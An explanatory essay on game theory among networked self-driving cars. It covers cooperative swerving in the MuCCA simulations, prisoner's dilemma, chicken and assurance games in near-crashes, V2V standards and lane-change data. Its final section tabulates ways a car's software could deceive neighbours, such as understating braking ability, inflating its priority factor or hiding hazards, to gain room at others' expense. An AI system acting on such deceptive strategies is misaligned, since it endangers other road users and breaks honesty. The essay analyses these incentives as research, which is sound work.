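# The Prisoner's Dilemma and Information Hiding Among Networked Self-Driving Cars in Near-Crashes

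## What do networked cars tell each other before a crash?

Networked self-driving cars steer and brake by software and exchange short radio messages with nearby vehicles. Engineers call this direct link vehicle-to-vehicle communication, or V2V, and its main purpose is safety. A car that receives its neighbours' positions and plans can react to things its own cameras and radar miss, and several cars acting together can avoid a collision that none of them could avoid alone. But a car that makes room for another takes on some risk to protect the other car's passengers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has several models of this conflict. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

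For example, two cars are travelling side by side on a motorway at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and a vehicle is stopped 22 metres ahead in the first car's lane. The first car can brake hard or swerve into the next lane, where the second car is. If the second car moves over by a metre or two, both get past.

### How two cars work out a joint swerve

Wartnaby and Bellan (2019), in *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control*, simulated networked cars avoiding a crash for the Multi-Car Collision Avoidance project (MuCCA), a consortium of engineering firms and Cranfield University. Without a leader or a vote, each car calculates two paths every 40 milliseconds and broadcasts both. The "planned" path is the safest one open to the car, given what the other cars have announced. The "desired" path is the one it would take if the other cooperating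 cars made way. When a car's software chooses a plan, it heavily penalizes overlap with another car's planned path. It also lightly penalizes overlap with another car's desired path, and this lighter penalty produces the cooperation.

At step 0 neither car has detected the obstacle, and both plan to drive straight on. At step 1 the first car, M1, has detected it. M1's desired path now swerves round the obstacle, but this would cut across the straight path that its neighbour, M2, has just announced, so M1 plans to brake. At step 2 M2 has received M1's desired path. M2 has only a weak preference for its own lane, so its best-scoring plan is now to swerve away from M1. At step 3 M1 receives M2's new plan, finds the space free, and changes its own plan from braking to swerving. The exchange takes three updates, or 120 milliseconds of simulated time. If a third car hems M2 in against the edge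 of the road, M2 can shift only slightly, and M1 keeps braking as it had already planned, so it is no worse off for having sent its desired path.

The penalties themselves deserve a look, because they decide who takes which risk. For a collision between cars A and B the cost is

$$C = W\left(|v_A - v_B|^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}v_{min}^2\right)$$

where the *v* terms are velocities, v_min is the speed of the slower vehicle and W is a weight that the designer sets. Hitting a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s costs 225W. Side-swiping a neighbour that is moving at the same 15 m/s costs about 56W, a quarter as much. With this term switched on, M1 might simply lean on its neighbour whether or not the neighbour cooperated, and Wartnaby and Bellan set it to zero in the introductory example for that reason. Elsewhere they gave collisions between two cooperating cars a somewhat lower weight than collisions with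 human-driven ones, and they made no attempt to justify this ethically. A car that joins the scheme thus becomes a slightly cheaper thing for its neighbours to hit.

Requests also differ in urgency, and each car broadcasts a priority factor along with its desired path:

$$K = 1 - \frac{C(\text{desired})}{C(\text{planned})}$$

The car requesting room calculates its own K. Suppose its planned path has a cost of 100. If its desired path has a cost of 10, K is 0.9 and the neighbours' software gives the request a lot of weight. With a desired path cost of 90, K is only 0.1 and the request has little effect.

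The method assumes that every equipped car runs the same algorithm and reports its own costs truthfully. A manufacturer could set the light penalty to zero, so that its cars never move over but still benefit when others do. It could also inflate K, so that its cars' requests come first. Wartnaby and Bellan consider neither possibility. They wanted to find out whether cars that all follow the algorithm can cooperate without a leader, and in simulation they mostly could. Five cars at 8 m/s got round an obstruction without a collision. Cooperation failed in a symmetrical case, with two cars in the outer lanes, an obstruction in front of each, and one gap between them. Both cars planned to take the gap, then to brake, then to take the gap again. Giving one car a five-metre head start solved this, but smaller asymmetries did not always work. The simulation also made cooperation easier, because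 human-driven vehicles kept a constant speed and direction and every message arrived exactly one update late.

### How much time there is

A near-crash is an encounter that will end in a collision unless at least one road user brakes or steers sharply. Its urgency is measured by time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the MuCCA scene, it is 22 / 15, or about 1.5 seconds.

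The time to collision also determines how hard a car must brake. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed *v* must brake at a steady *v*/(2*T*), where *T* is the time to collision. At 15 m/s and 1.5 seconds that is 5 m/s², which is hard braking but only half of what the simulated cars could manage, so M1 could have stopped. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the same 1.5 seconds requires 10 m/s², about the limit for good tyres on a dry road. The case for a joint swerve therefore depends on high speeds. Wartnaby and Bellan more or less concede this. They tuned their weights to favour swerving so that the cooperation would show, and they expect that a production system might just brake earlier and harder. For traffic above roughly 50 km/h, a time to collision under two seconds is a workable criterion for a near-crash, since at two seconds a car must brake at nearly 4 m/s² from 15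 m/s and 7.5 m/s² from 30 m/s.

Standard V2V systems continuously broadcast each car's *state*. In the American format, the basic safety message, a car gives its position, speed, heading, acceleration and braking status. SAE International's *On-Board System Requirements for V2V Safety Communications* (2026) sets requirements for the equipment that sends and receives it. The European equivalent is the cooperative awareness message. The usual full rate is ten messages a second. *Hazard* messages go out only when something happens, such as an emergency stop, a sudden queue or a driver on the wrong side of the road. Messages about *intentions* contain the path that a car is going to take or would like to take. MuCCA's pair of paths is an example. Wartnaby and Bellan took the idea from the Manoeuvre Cooperation Message, which the TransAID project had proposed for manoeuvres such as lane changes.

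These differences matter when the sender could gain by misleading other cars. A state message describes the sender's current state, which a nearby car with radar can often check against its own measurements. A hazard message is useful because it may concern a stretch of road that the receiver cannot see, but this also makes it harder to check. An intention message cannot be confirmed when it is sent, because a car can announce a swerve and then drive straight on. Digital certificates show that a message comes from an authorised device, but not that the car will do what it announced.

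At ten messages a second, each car can send about fifteen in the 1.5 seconds before impact. MuCCA's three updates would take 0.3 seconds at that rate, during which a car at 30 m/s travels nine metres. Wartnaby and Bellan's unoptimised program also needed around 100 milliseconds of calculation per vehicle on a desktop processor, more than twice the 40-millisecond interval it was simulating. The car then needs one second to move two metres sideways, even at a fairly violent steady acceleration of 4 m/s². That leaves half a second for communication, which is enough for one request and answer but not for repeated negotiation.

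### What is on the road in 2026

The largest European deployment is Volkswagen's Car2X system. Autocar reports the company's figure of more than two million equipped vehicles, including versions of the Golf, the Tiguan and the electric ID models. The cars exchange warnings at ranges of up to 800 metres over a form of Wi-Fi, without a mobile network. The format is open to all manufacturers and the exchanges are anonymous. In Germany 1,000 roadworks trailers carry the equipment, and Austria has put roadside units along its motorways. The system mostly warns drivers about emergency braking ahead, a queue, an approaching ambulance or an object in the road. Combined with Volkswagen's driver-assistance package, it could also slow the car for a queue still out of sight.

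India's road transport ministry has proposed going further by making V2V compulsory. Mint's *Govt moots mandatory vehicle-to-vehicle communication in new vehicles from October 2028* describes draft rules under which any V2V unit in a vehicle built from October 2027 must meet a new national standard, AIS-230, and every new vehicle must have a unit from October 2028. The requirement covers two- and three-wheelers as well as cars and lorries. The receiving system compares the other vehicle's position, speed and direction with its own, predicts whether the two will collide, and alerts the driver or intervenes. The ministry, quoted in Business Standard's *From Oct 2028, new vehicles may be required to talk*, argues that V2V can supply information "beyond the direct line of sight", which on-board sensors cannot. The public had until late August 2026 to comment. 5GAA (2026), the industry association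 behind the cellular radio technology that AIS-230 prescribes, welcomed the draft's aim in a reply dated 26 August. Volkswagen's Wi-Fi-based radios and India's cellular ones could not exchange messages directly.

AIS-230 starts with alerts for emergency braking, forward collisions, wrong-way driving and emergency vehicles. Like Volkswagen's warnings, these concern state and hazards, and neither system includes requests for another car to move over. No robotaxi operator is publicly known to exchange manoeuvre plans with a rival's cars, and one company's software appears to respond to another company's vehicle much as it does to a human driver, by observing it. So joint swerves between cars of competing makes have happened only in simulations and on test tracks, and any claim about how such cars would treat each other rests on theory for now.

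### Two prisoners, and two cars

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, made up the story of the prisoners in 1950 to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised at the RAND Corporation. Police hold two men in separate cells on a joint charge. If only one confesses, he receives a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free.

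| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B +1 |
| **A confesses** | A +1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

The two men are the *players*, and the numbers are their *payoffs*, which measure how good each outcome is for that player. If B stays silent, A gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. If B confesses, A loses 1 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. Confessing is better for A in both cases, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, and the same is true for B. So both confess and lose 1, although both could have had 0. The pair of confessions is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either man could gain by confessing. Any game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma, with silence as the cooperative move and confession as defection.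 Keeping the men in separate cells matters less than it seems to, because even if they could promise each other silence by telephone, the payoffs would not change.

In traffic, cooperating means giving way and defecting means holding course. The player is whoever decides how the car responds. Nobody in the car makes that decision in 1.5 seconds, so in practice the player is the company that wrote the driving software, perhaps years before. MuCCA's simulated cars were therefore not playing a game against each other in any interesting sense, because a single designer had chosen how all of them behaved. A conflict can arise when different companies, answerable to different customers, each write their own software.

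The American writer David Weinberger raised an early version of this worry in *Will a Google car sacrifice you for the sake of the many?* (2014). He supposed that a car on its own would protect its passengers, whereas networked cars might follow the directive "Minimize the amount of harm to humans overall." In his example, a pedestrian darts into a busy street. The surrounding cars compute a plan that saves the pedestrian and causes a few minor collisions, but it requires one car to drive into a concrete piling, with a 95 per cent chance of killing its passenger. Weinberger thought that networked cars would probably follow some rule like this, and he worried mainly that people do not agree on how to count the harms.

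Weinberger does not mention the prisoner's dilemma, and the crash in his example is not one, because the passenger who dies gains nothing from everyone's cooperation. The dilemma arises earlier, when companies write the software. If every car follows the joint plan, each passenger's overall risk falls, since a passenger is more likely to be saved by the plan than sacrificed. The risk is lower still in a car that is exempt while all the others follow the plan. If the other cars are exempt, a company that complies alone only exposes its own customers to being sacrificed. Each company therefore does better by exempting its cars, whatever the others do, but if all of them do so, everyone loses the plan's benefit. Weinberger comes close to this later in the essay, where he imagines a rival manufacturer that programs its cars to get ahead of those that keep the rules, and asks whether Google's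 cars might form a cordon to block them, but that example involves faster journeys rather than lives.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) brings the terms cooperation and defection into this discussion. The research agenda uses self-driving vehicles as one of its two opening illustrations. Some of its examples are about communication, such as whether a car can warn the cars behind it of debris, or coordinate with "another brand of driver AI" closely enough to travel in convoy. Others are about commitment. Car B may make space for car A to cross several lanes of busy traffic, but only if A commits to moving on and not staying in B's lane. A driver waiting for a parking space would let other cars through if they could credibly promise not to "defect" by taking it.

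These examples show why a message may not be enough, but they unfold slowly. A car that loses a parking space to a cheat loses a few minutes, and car B can watch what A does and close the gap again. A car that has already swerved to make room at 30 m/s can't recover in this way. Dafoe and colleagues also give no payoffs for an emergency, and the order of the payoffs determines which game the cars are playing. If two cars that both hold course hit each other, each may prefer giving way to crashing, and the game is then chicken, where defection is not dominant. If each car would prefer to give way as long as it could count on the other to do the same, the game is an assurance game, and each car lacks confidence that the other will give way.

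## Is a near-crash a prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose two cars, A and B, with software from rival companies, are about to collide. Each can give way or hold course, and each is programmed to protect only its own occupants. The numbers below are made-up scores for the expected harm to each car's occupants, combining the chance of an injury with its severity. Lower scores are better here, whereas higher numbers were better for the two prisoners.

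| | B gives way | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | A 2, B 2 | A 10, B 1 |
| **A holds course** | A 1, B 10 | A 8, B 8 |

With the numbers in the table, the near-crash is a prisoner's dilemma. If B gives way, A's occupants suffer 2 if A also gives way and 1 if it holds course. If B holds course, they suffer 10 if A gives way and 8 if it holds course. Holding course is therefore A's dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetrical, it is B's as well. Both cars hold course and both sets of occupants suffer 8, although they would have suffered only 2 if both cars had given way.

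A has two incentives to hold, which Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, call greed and fear. Greed is the gain from holding when the other car gives way, worth one point here (1 instead of 2). Fear is the gain from not being the only car to give way, worth two points (8 instead of 10). A prisoner's dilemma requires both, so if the numbers change and only one incentive remains, the cars are playing a different game.

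### Chicken

A collision is worse at higher speeds, so suppose each car suffers 100 if both hold course. A still does better by holding if B gives way, so greed remains. But if B holds, A suffers 10 by giving way and 100 by holding, so A should give way, and fear is no longer a reason to hold. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It has two equilibria in which one car holds and the other gives way, and each car does better as the one that holds.

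In a third equilibrium, both cars choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that B gives way. The harm that A can expect is then

$$\text{if A gives way:}\quad 2p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 8p$$

$$\text{if A holds course:}\quad 1p + 100(1-p) = 100 - 99p$$

A's expected harm is the same for either move when 91*p* = 90, so *p* is 90/91, or about 98.9 per cent. If both cars give way with this probability, neither can reduce its expected harm by changing its own probability. Both then hold course in one encounter out of 8,281 on average, and each can expect harm of about 2.09, only slightly more than the 2 it would suffer if both always gave way.

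A milder crash makes this equilibrium worse. If the harm when both cars hold is 12 instead of 100, each car gives way only two times in three, both hold in one encounter out of nine, and the expected harm rises to about 4.7. If that harm falls below 10, the fear incentive returns and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two companies whose estimates of the same crash differ slightly could therefore disagree about which game their cars are in.

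No company is likely to sell a car that randomly refuses to give way one time in 91. Priority rules work better. If the rule is that the car on the left gives way, each car does best by obeying it as long as the other does, because the car on the left suffers 10 if it gives way and 100 if it holds course. In the prisoner's dilemma the same rule fails, because the car on the left suffers 10 if it gives way but only 8 if it holds course. It will therefore hold course unless something else, such as legal liability, makes that the worse option.

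### The assurance game

With greed removed from the first table instead, each car suffers 1 if both give way, and a car that holds course while the other gives way suffers 2.

| | B gives way | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | A 1, B 1 | A 10, B 2 |
| **A holds course** | A 2, B 10 | A 8, B 8 |

Neither car can gain by exploiting the other. If A knew that B would give way, A would too. But giving way alone is still the worst outcome, so A's choice depends on how likely B is to cooperate:

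$$\text{if A gives way:}\quad 1p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 9p$$

$$\text{if A holds course:}\quad 2p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 6p$$

Giving way is better when 10 − 9*p* is less than 8 − 6*p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. At 70 per cent, A's expected loss is 3.7 if it gives way and 3.8 if it holds, so it should give way. At 60 per cent, the losses are 4.6 and 4.4, so it should hold.

It is an equilibrium for both cars to give way, and also for both to hold course. Suppose each company estimates from the test data it has that the other's cars give way 60 per cent of the time. Both companies then program their cars to hold course, and the true rate falls to zero. The occupants suffer a harm of 8 instead of 1, even though neither company wanted to take advantage of the other.

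### What each car expects of the other

A car's best move under each table depends on its expectations as follows.

| Chance that the other car gives way | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hold | Give way | Hold |
| 80% | Hold | Give way | Give way |
| 99.5% | Hold | Hold | Give way |

In the assurance game, cooperation breaks down because each car expects the other to defect, so anything that makes each car more than two-thirds confident that the other will give way restores it. A good safety record might be enough. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence helps, because a car does better by holding course even when it is certain the other will give way. The prospect of meeting again can change that. In chicken, confidence makes things worse, because A holds course once it is more than 98.9 per cent sure that B will give way.

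A crash in which both cars held course might look the same to an investigator in all three games. But telling the companies to be less selfish would be pointless in an assurance game, because they already preferred to cooperate, and publishing their safety records would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which collisions fit which table?

A near-crash can be a prisoner's dilemma only if, oddly, giving way alone is worse for a car than the crash that follows when neither gives way. For example, two cars might meet head-on on a narrow road along the top of an embankment. If both move half a metre towards the edge, they get past with their outer wheels on the grass. If only one makes room, it has to leave the road and may roll down the bank. If neither does, they collide. At 80 km/h the collision would probably be far worse than leaving the road, so the game is chicken. At 20 km/h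 leaving the road may be worse, which would make it a prisoner's dilemma.

At 20 km/h, however, the cars can avoid a crash by braking gently, at about 1.8 m/s² each, if they start 1.5 seconds before impact. Stopping would be in doubt only on ice, or if the cars first detected each other about half a second before impact. A near-crash is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if braking can't prevent the crash and the crash is mild enough to be better for each car than giving way. Few head-on encounters will meet both conditions.

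The assurance game could arise on the same embankment. Suppose the cars clip each other unless both move. A car that moves alone gets clipped while its wheels are on soft ground, and goes down the bank. The car that holds gets clipped too, so it would have done better to move as well.

Cars travelling side by side have more reason for fear at high speed, because they move at nearly the same velocity and a collision between them can be slight. Under the cost formula that Wartnaby and Bellan used for the MuCCA cars, two cars that drift together sideways at 2 m/s while both travel at 30 m/s score 229W, while a car that leaves the road at 30 m/s and hits a post scores 900W. But the formula doesn't account for the possibility that a car nudged at 30 m/s may spin, so it is uncertain which outcome is really worse.

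Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, doubt that there is much conflict here. They say two autonomous vehicles on the same road have nearly identical goals, since a collision would harm both far more than either could gain from, say, a risky overtaking manoeuvre. This describes ordinary driving fairly well. It also fits chicken with a crash score of 100, where the cars agree on which outcome to avoid and disagree only about which of them takes the 10. It fits less well once some harm is unavoidable and the remaining question is who suffers it.

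### One car needs room and the other has it

Vicini, Albut and colleagues modelled an emergency close to the MuCCA scene in *Decision Making via Game Theory for Autonomous Vehicles*. Two autonomous cars are driving side by side on a two-lane road when a deer appears in front of the left car. Each car can stay in its lane or swerve right, which would take the right car off the road. Converted to harms, their sample values are 0 for driving on along a clear lane, 1 for leaving the road, 2 for hitting the deer and 3 for hitting the other car.

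| | Neighbour leaves the road | Neighbour stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatened car swerves** | Threatened 0, neighbour 1 | Threatened 3, neighbour 3 |
| **Threatened car stays** | Threatened 2, neighbour 1 | Threatened 2, neighbour 0 |

Vicini and colleagues describe the near-crash as a game of chicken. In one equilibrium, the neighbour leaves the road and the threatened car takes its place. In another, both stay in lane and the threatened car hits the deer. The threatened car prefers the first, and the neighbour prefers the second. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the threatened car swerves one time in three, the neighbour makes room one time in three, and the two cars collide two times in nine.

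The game only loosely resembles chicken, because mutual cooperation doesn't help here. If the threatened car stays in its lane and the neighbour leaves the road anyway, one car hits the deer and the other goes into the ditch needlessly. The games differ because the cars' roles here are unequal. Only the neighbour can make room, and the threatened car has nothing to offer in return. If the neighbour lost 4 instead of 1 by leaving the road, it would never do so, and the threatened car would hit the deer. The neighbour would be refusing to help, but the game still would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

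The static game's two most important assumptions are that both cars know all the payoffs and that they decide at the same moment. MuCCA's cars in effect took turns, so the threatened car knew the space was free before it moved over. Taking turns rules out the two-in-nine collisions as long as the neighbour does what it announced.

### The car that never takes a risk

Researchers on self-driving cars have studied Chicken more than the other games, largely because of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. If a car always stops for people in its way, they learn that they can step in front of it at any time, and the car may hardly move on a busy street.

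Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled two vehicles approaching an unmarked junction, or equally a vehicle and a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing. In their model, "sequential chicken", the two parties move along strips of squares towards the point where their paths cross. On each turn both choose at the same time between going slowly (one square) and going fast (two squares). Going slowly costs time, and arriving together costs both of them a large penalty. If *y* and *x* are the squares each still has to cover, the value *V* of the position is

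$$V(y,x) = \text{Nash}\begin{pmatrix} V(y-1,\,x-1) & V(y-1,\,x-2) \\ V(y-2,\,x-1) & V(y-2,\,x-2) \end{pmatrix}$$

where "Nash" stands for what each party can expect at the Nash equilibrium of the small game in the brackets. The four entries are the positions that could come next. The solution begins at the crossing point, where the outcomes are known, and works backwards.

If the two parties are evenly matched, each should slow down with a small probability when they are far apart, and this probability rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them slows down, the contest is over and the other goes first. At the equilibrium, the chance that both keep going until they collide can be tiny, but it is never zero. A car that removed this chance would lose every contest, because anyone who knew how it behaved could safely go first.

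The same holds in the chicken table above. A fleet that always gives way suffers 10 each time it meets a rival that has noticed this, and the rival suffers 1. At the mixed equilibrium, both would suffer about 2.09. However, the pedestrian who exploits a cautious car delays it by only some seconds, while a near-crash can injure people. Nobody steers into a near-crash to win it, so this kind of exploitation would more likely come from software that merges into smaller gaps in front of cars known to brake.

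Eight years later, Soni and Fox (2026) ran an experiment with people and a real vehicle. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, 27 pedestrians each walked across the path of a small self-driving car 20 times. The car used the model to choose between full and half speed. For safety, its firmware capped its speed at 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking pace. An experimenter on board could cut the power at any time.

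The recordings contained 572 observations in which a pedestrian and the car were on course to meet. The pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of these. The closer they got, the more likely the pedestrian was to have slowed down, much as the model predicts. Soni and Fox found that the model best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour if a collision was as bad as losing three seconds. People would presumably give up far more than three seconds to avoid being run over, but these pedestrians knew that the car was moving very slowly and that somebody could stop it. There were three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator. Within the last metre, nearly all pedestrians yielded, whereas the model predicts that about half would.

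The experiment supports the model's account of when people slow down, but shows almost nothing about how much danger they accept in real traffic. The model also differs greatly from a near-crash, because neither party can steer or come to a full stop, and the only signal is how fast each is moving. Fox and colleagues note that other signals might reduce the necessary chance of a collision. V2V messages are an obvious candidate, at least if a car has reason to believe them.

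In chicken, a car that can commit itself before the other decides has a large advantage. Once A is committed to holding course, B's best reply is to give way, so A suffers 1 and B suffers 10. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) studies this with a bridge-crossing game in which a self-driving car and a human driver each start with 13 cents and lose one cent for every step they take to get across. ("Stackelberg" is economists' term for games where one party commits first.) If the self-driving car commits first, its most profitable policy is always to cross first, wherever the two cars start. The game contains no injuries, but it shows that a company serving its own customers has some reason to make its cars stubborn and to let this be known.

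### Dilemmas that begin before the emergency

Deciding how to program the cars can be a prisoner's dilemma, even though the single encounter with the deer was not. Imagine emergencies in which one car needs room and the other can move over to provide it. The occupants of the car in need suffer 10 units of harm without room and 2 with it. The occupants of the other car suffer 1 if it moves over and 0 if it does not. Each company's cars are in need half the time and able to help the other half, and they meet only the other company's cars. Their occupants suffer the following average harm per emergency.

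| | B's cars make room | B's cars never do |
|---|---|---|
| **A's cars make room** | A 1.5, B 1.5 | A 5.5, B 1 |
| **A's cars never do** | A 1, B 5.5 | A 5, B 5 |

Company A reduces its own customers' harm by half a point if it programs its cars never to make room, whatever company B does. If both companies reason like this, their customers suffer 5 points of harm instead of 1.5. This can happen in physically ordinary near-crashes, because making room harms the helping car only a little and spares the other car a lot. It is probably the most realistic way for networked cars to end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

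The result depends on each company's cars meeting only other companies' cars. A car that makes room loses 1 and spares the other car a loss of 8, so if more than one in eight of the cars needing help belong to the helper's own company, that company's customers are better off overall when its cars make room for everybody. A company with a large fleet may therefore cooperate out of self-interest where one with a small fleet would not. But if the company's software can identify its own cars, it can do even better by helping only those.

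Following distance is another choice made before the emergency. A car that hangs back leaves space for its neighbours to swerve into, but it loses a little time, and more if others keep cutting in. It would leave some of that space anyway to avoid hitting the car in front. The dilemma concerns any space beyond that, which mostly protects other people.

Prisoner's dilemmas are easier to find when the harm is delay rather than a crash. Vicini and colleagues mention an earlier study that treated autonomous cars at a roundabout as players in a prisoner's dilemma, with the aim of reducing waiting time. This is plausible because two cars that both push into a roundabout can usually still brake. They block each other and lose several seconds, which may be no worse for either than letting the other go first and then waiting for whoever comes next. At 80 km/h, the same two cars would be playing chicken,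 because a crash would be worse for each of them than yielding.

### More than two cars

The first harm table can be extended to any number of cars. For five, let *k* be the number of *other* cars that hold course, from zero to four, and suppose that each one adds the same amount of harm:

$$\text{giving way:}\quad 2 + 2k \qquad\qquad \text{holding course:}\quad 1 + 1.75k$$

When *k* is zero, a car that cooperates scores 2 and a car that holds scores 1. When *k* is four, the scores are 10 and 8, as before. Holding is better at every value of *k*, so all five cars hold and suffer 8 each. If all five are cooperating and one defects, it lowers its own score by one point and raises each of the other four by two. The total damage is eight times the defector's gain, but none of the other cars can prevent its share by defecting too.

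The assurance game also gets harder with more cars. Suppose a joint swerve works only if all five cars take part, and one refusal has the same effect as B's refusal in the two-car game. A car should join only if the chance that *all four* others will join is above 2/3. If they decide independently, each has to be just over 90 per cent likely to join, because 0.9 to the fourth power is 0.656, whereas in the two-car game any likelihood above 2/3 was enough. MuCCA's five simulated cars did not face this problem, because they all ran the same algorithm.

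Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues, in *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, found prisoner's dilemmas with many players in simulated traffic on a two-lane loop. Cooperators stayed in their lane and defectors changed lanes to get ahead. A driver's payoff was speed, and society's payoff was the total flow of traffic. When the road was a tenth full, nearly everyone drove at top speed whether or not they changed lanes. At densities of about 16 and 21 per cent of the maximum, drivers faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each went faster by changing lanes whatever the others did, but traffic flowed best if nobody changed lanes. At 60 per cent, in a jam, changing lanes helped both individual drivers and the total flow because it filled unused gaps.

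Dilemmas did not appear throughout the middle range. At 18 per cent density, between the two densities that produced them, lane changing was again best for everybody. Tanimoto and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that moderately dense traffic can contain prisoner's dilemmas, but their simulation does not show how common they are. Its payoff is speed, so it concerns traffic jams rather than injuries.

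Most models avoid large groups. Ten cars with two possible moves each have 1,024 joint outcomes. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids this by assuming that a merging car interacts only with its immediate neighbours in the queue, which reduces the problem to pairs that either yield or do not. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, reviewed 88 articles and found that researchers had studied two-player games most, although two players seem too few for a four-arm junction with 32 potential conflict points between motor vehicles. Most of the models also assumed that all players know one another's payoffs, which is a strong assumption about rival companies' software.

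### Lane changes on real roads

Chung and colleagues looked for these games in 7,636 real lane changes that Waymo's self-driving cars had recorded in American cities. The players were the car changing lanes and the car behind it in the new lane. A Waymo car was one of the two in 2,239 cases, and people drove both cars in the rest. An algorithm sorted each car's behaviour into two groups. Abrupt lane changes counted as defection and smoother ones as cooperation. The car behind counted as cooperating if it slowed to make room.

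The researchers could not observe the payoffs, so they estimated them. They assumed that drivers usually choose the better option given the speeds and gaps just before the lane change, then calculated which payoffs would best explain the choices. By these estimates, the driver changing lanes faced one of the three games in about 4 per cent of cases and the following driver in about 11 per cent. The totals for each game follow.

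| | Car changing lanes | Car behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Assurance game | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| None of these | 7,367 | 6,788 |

The two drivers seldom faced the same game. Both had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in only one of the 7,636 lane changes, and both were in an assurance game in only 17. When a follower had an incentive to defect, the other driver's payoffs usually contained no dilemma. Symmetrical textbook tables, including the ones above, seem to describe ordinary lane changes poorly.

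Near-crashes may be games of chicken more often than it appears from these data. Chung and colleagues included only completed lane changes, leaving out attempts that failed because the follower would not yield. Both cars "defected" in almost a third of cases, which generally meant that one changed lanes briskly in front of another that did not slow down much. In chicken, mutual defection is a disaster, and the data contain hardly any disasters. They also contain no encounters between two self-driving cars. Because of inaccuracies in the dataset, Chung and colleagues offer the study mainly as a method.

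Waymo's cars cooperated more often than human drivers by this measure. They changed lanes smoothly in 69 per cent of cases, against 58 per cent for people, and made room when following in 33 per cent, against 26 per cent. This does not show how they would behave towards a rival's car when making room carried a real risk.

### The same goal, different rules of the road

Cars can also collide without any conflict of interest. In a case study, Hammond and colleagues simulated two cars on a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle coming up behind. Both cars had the goal of letting it through. Each car's driver was a copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already dated when the report appeared. One copy had received extra training on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which in this experiment required them to pull over to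 the left. A separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene to both drivers in words, and each then picked an action such as "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if the cars' moves conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 runs, or 77.5 per cent. Two copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The gap is not very surprising, because the experimenters had taught the two specialised models opposite habits. It is more interesting that neither model adapted to the other in most runs. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and say it may not reflect real cases, which involve complex sensors and continuous control of the vehicle, so the failure rate is not a forecast for real cars.

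The game itself differs from the three above: everyone does well if both cars go right or both go left, and everyone loses if they choose differently. Neither car can gain at the other's expense, but even a car that can count on the other to cooperate may pull over to the wrong side, because it doesn't know which side the other will choose. Hammond and colleagues note that when the parties share the same preferences and can communicate, one of them can announce its move and the others can follow, since nobody has a reason to lie.

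## Why would a car hide or misreport what it knows?

The cars in the emergency-vehicle experiment had no reason to send each other false messages. In a game of chicken, however, each car does better if the other gives way, so a company could gain from software that sends misleading messages.

### What only one car knows

*Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) names antagonism, selfishness and privacy as reasons for a robot to deceive. As is usual in game theory, it describes a robot's private information as its *type*, such as how sharply it can turn. Each robot knows its own type, while the others know only which types are possible and must estimate how likely each one is. They watch the robot move and revise their estimates with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence.

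A networked car could know several things that its neighbours do not.

| What the car knows | How it could mislead others | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| How hard it can brake | Understate it | Others give way |
| Its load | Claim to be too heavy to swerve safely | Others do the swerving |
| Its occupants | Hide that it is empty, or exaggerate their number | Others take more care not to hit it |
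| Its intended path | Conceal a lane change until it has begun | Others cannot close the gap |
| The harm it faces without help | Overstate it | Its request for room comes first |
| A hazard that others cannot see | Keep quiet about it | It reaches the clear lane first |
| How its software treats other cars | Claim that it never gives way | Others stop contesting the space |

A company could inflate the MuCCA cars' priority factor, K, by overstating the cost of braking. If a car's true cost is 20 for braking and 10 for swerving into its neighbour's lane, K is 0.5. If the software puts the cost of braking at 100 instead, K rises to 0.9.

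Which lie helps a car depends on the game. Huang and Zhu simulated a chase in which the evader hid its destination and the pursuer hid how manoeuvrable it was. A clumsy pursuer could gain by posing as an agile one, but not the other way round. In chicken, seeming clumsy helps, because if one car can't get out of the way, the other has to. Huang and Zhu also found that robots could largely overcome a false initial belief by watching how the other moved. A car in a near-crash, however, may have only a second or so to watch.

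### Silence, selective disclosure and false statements

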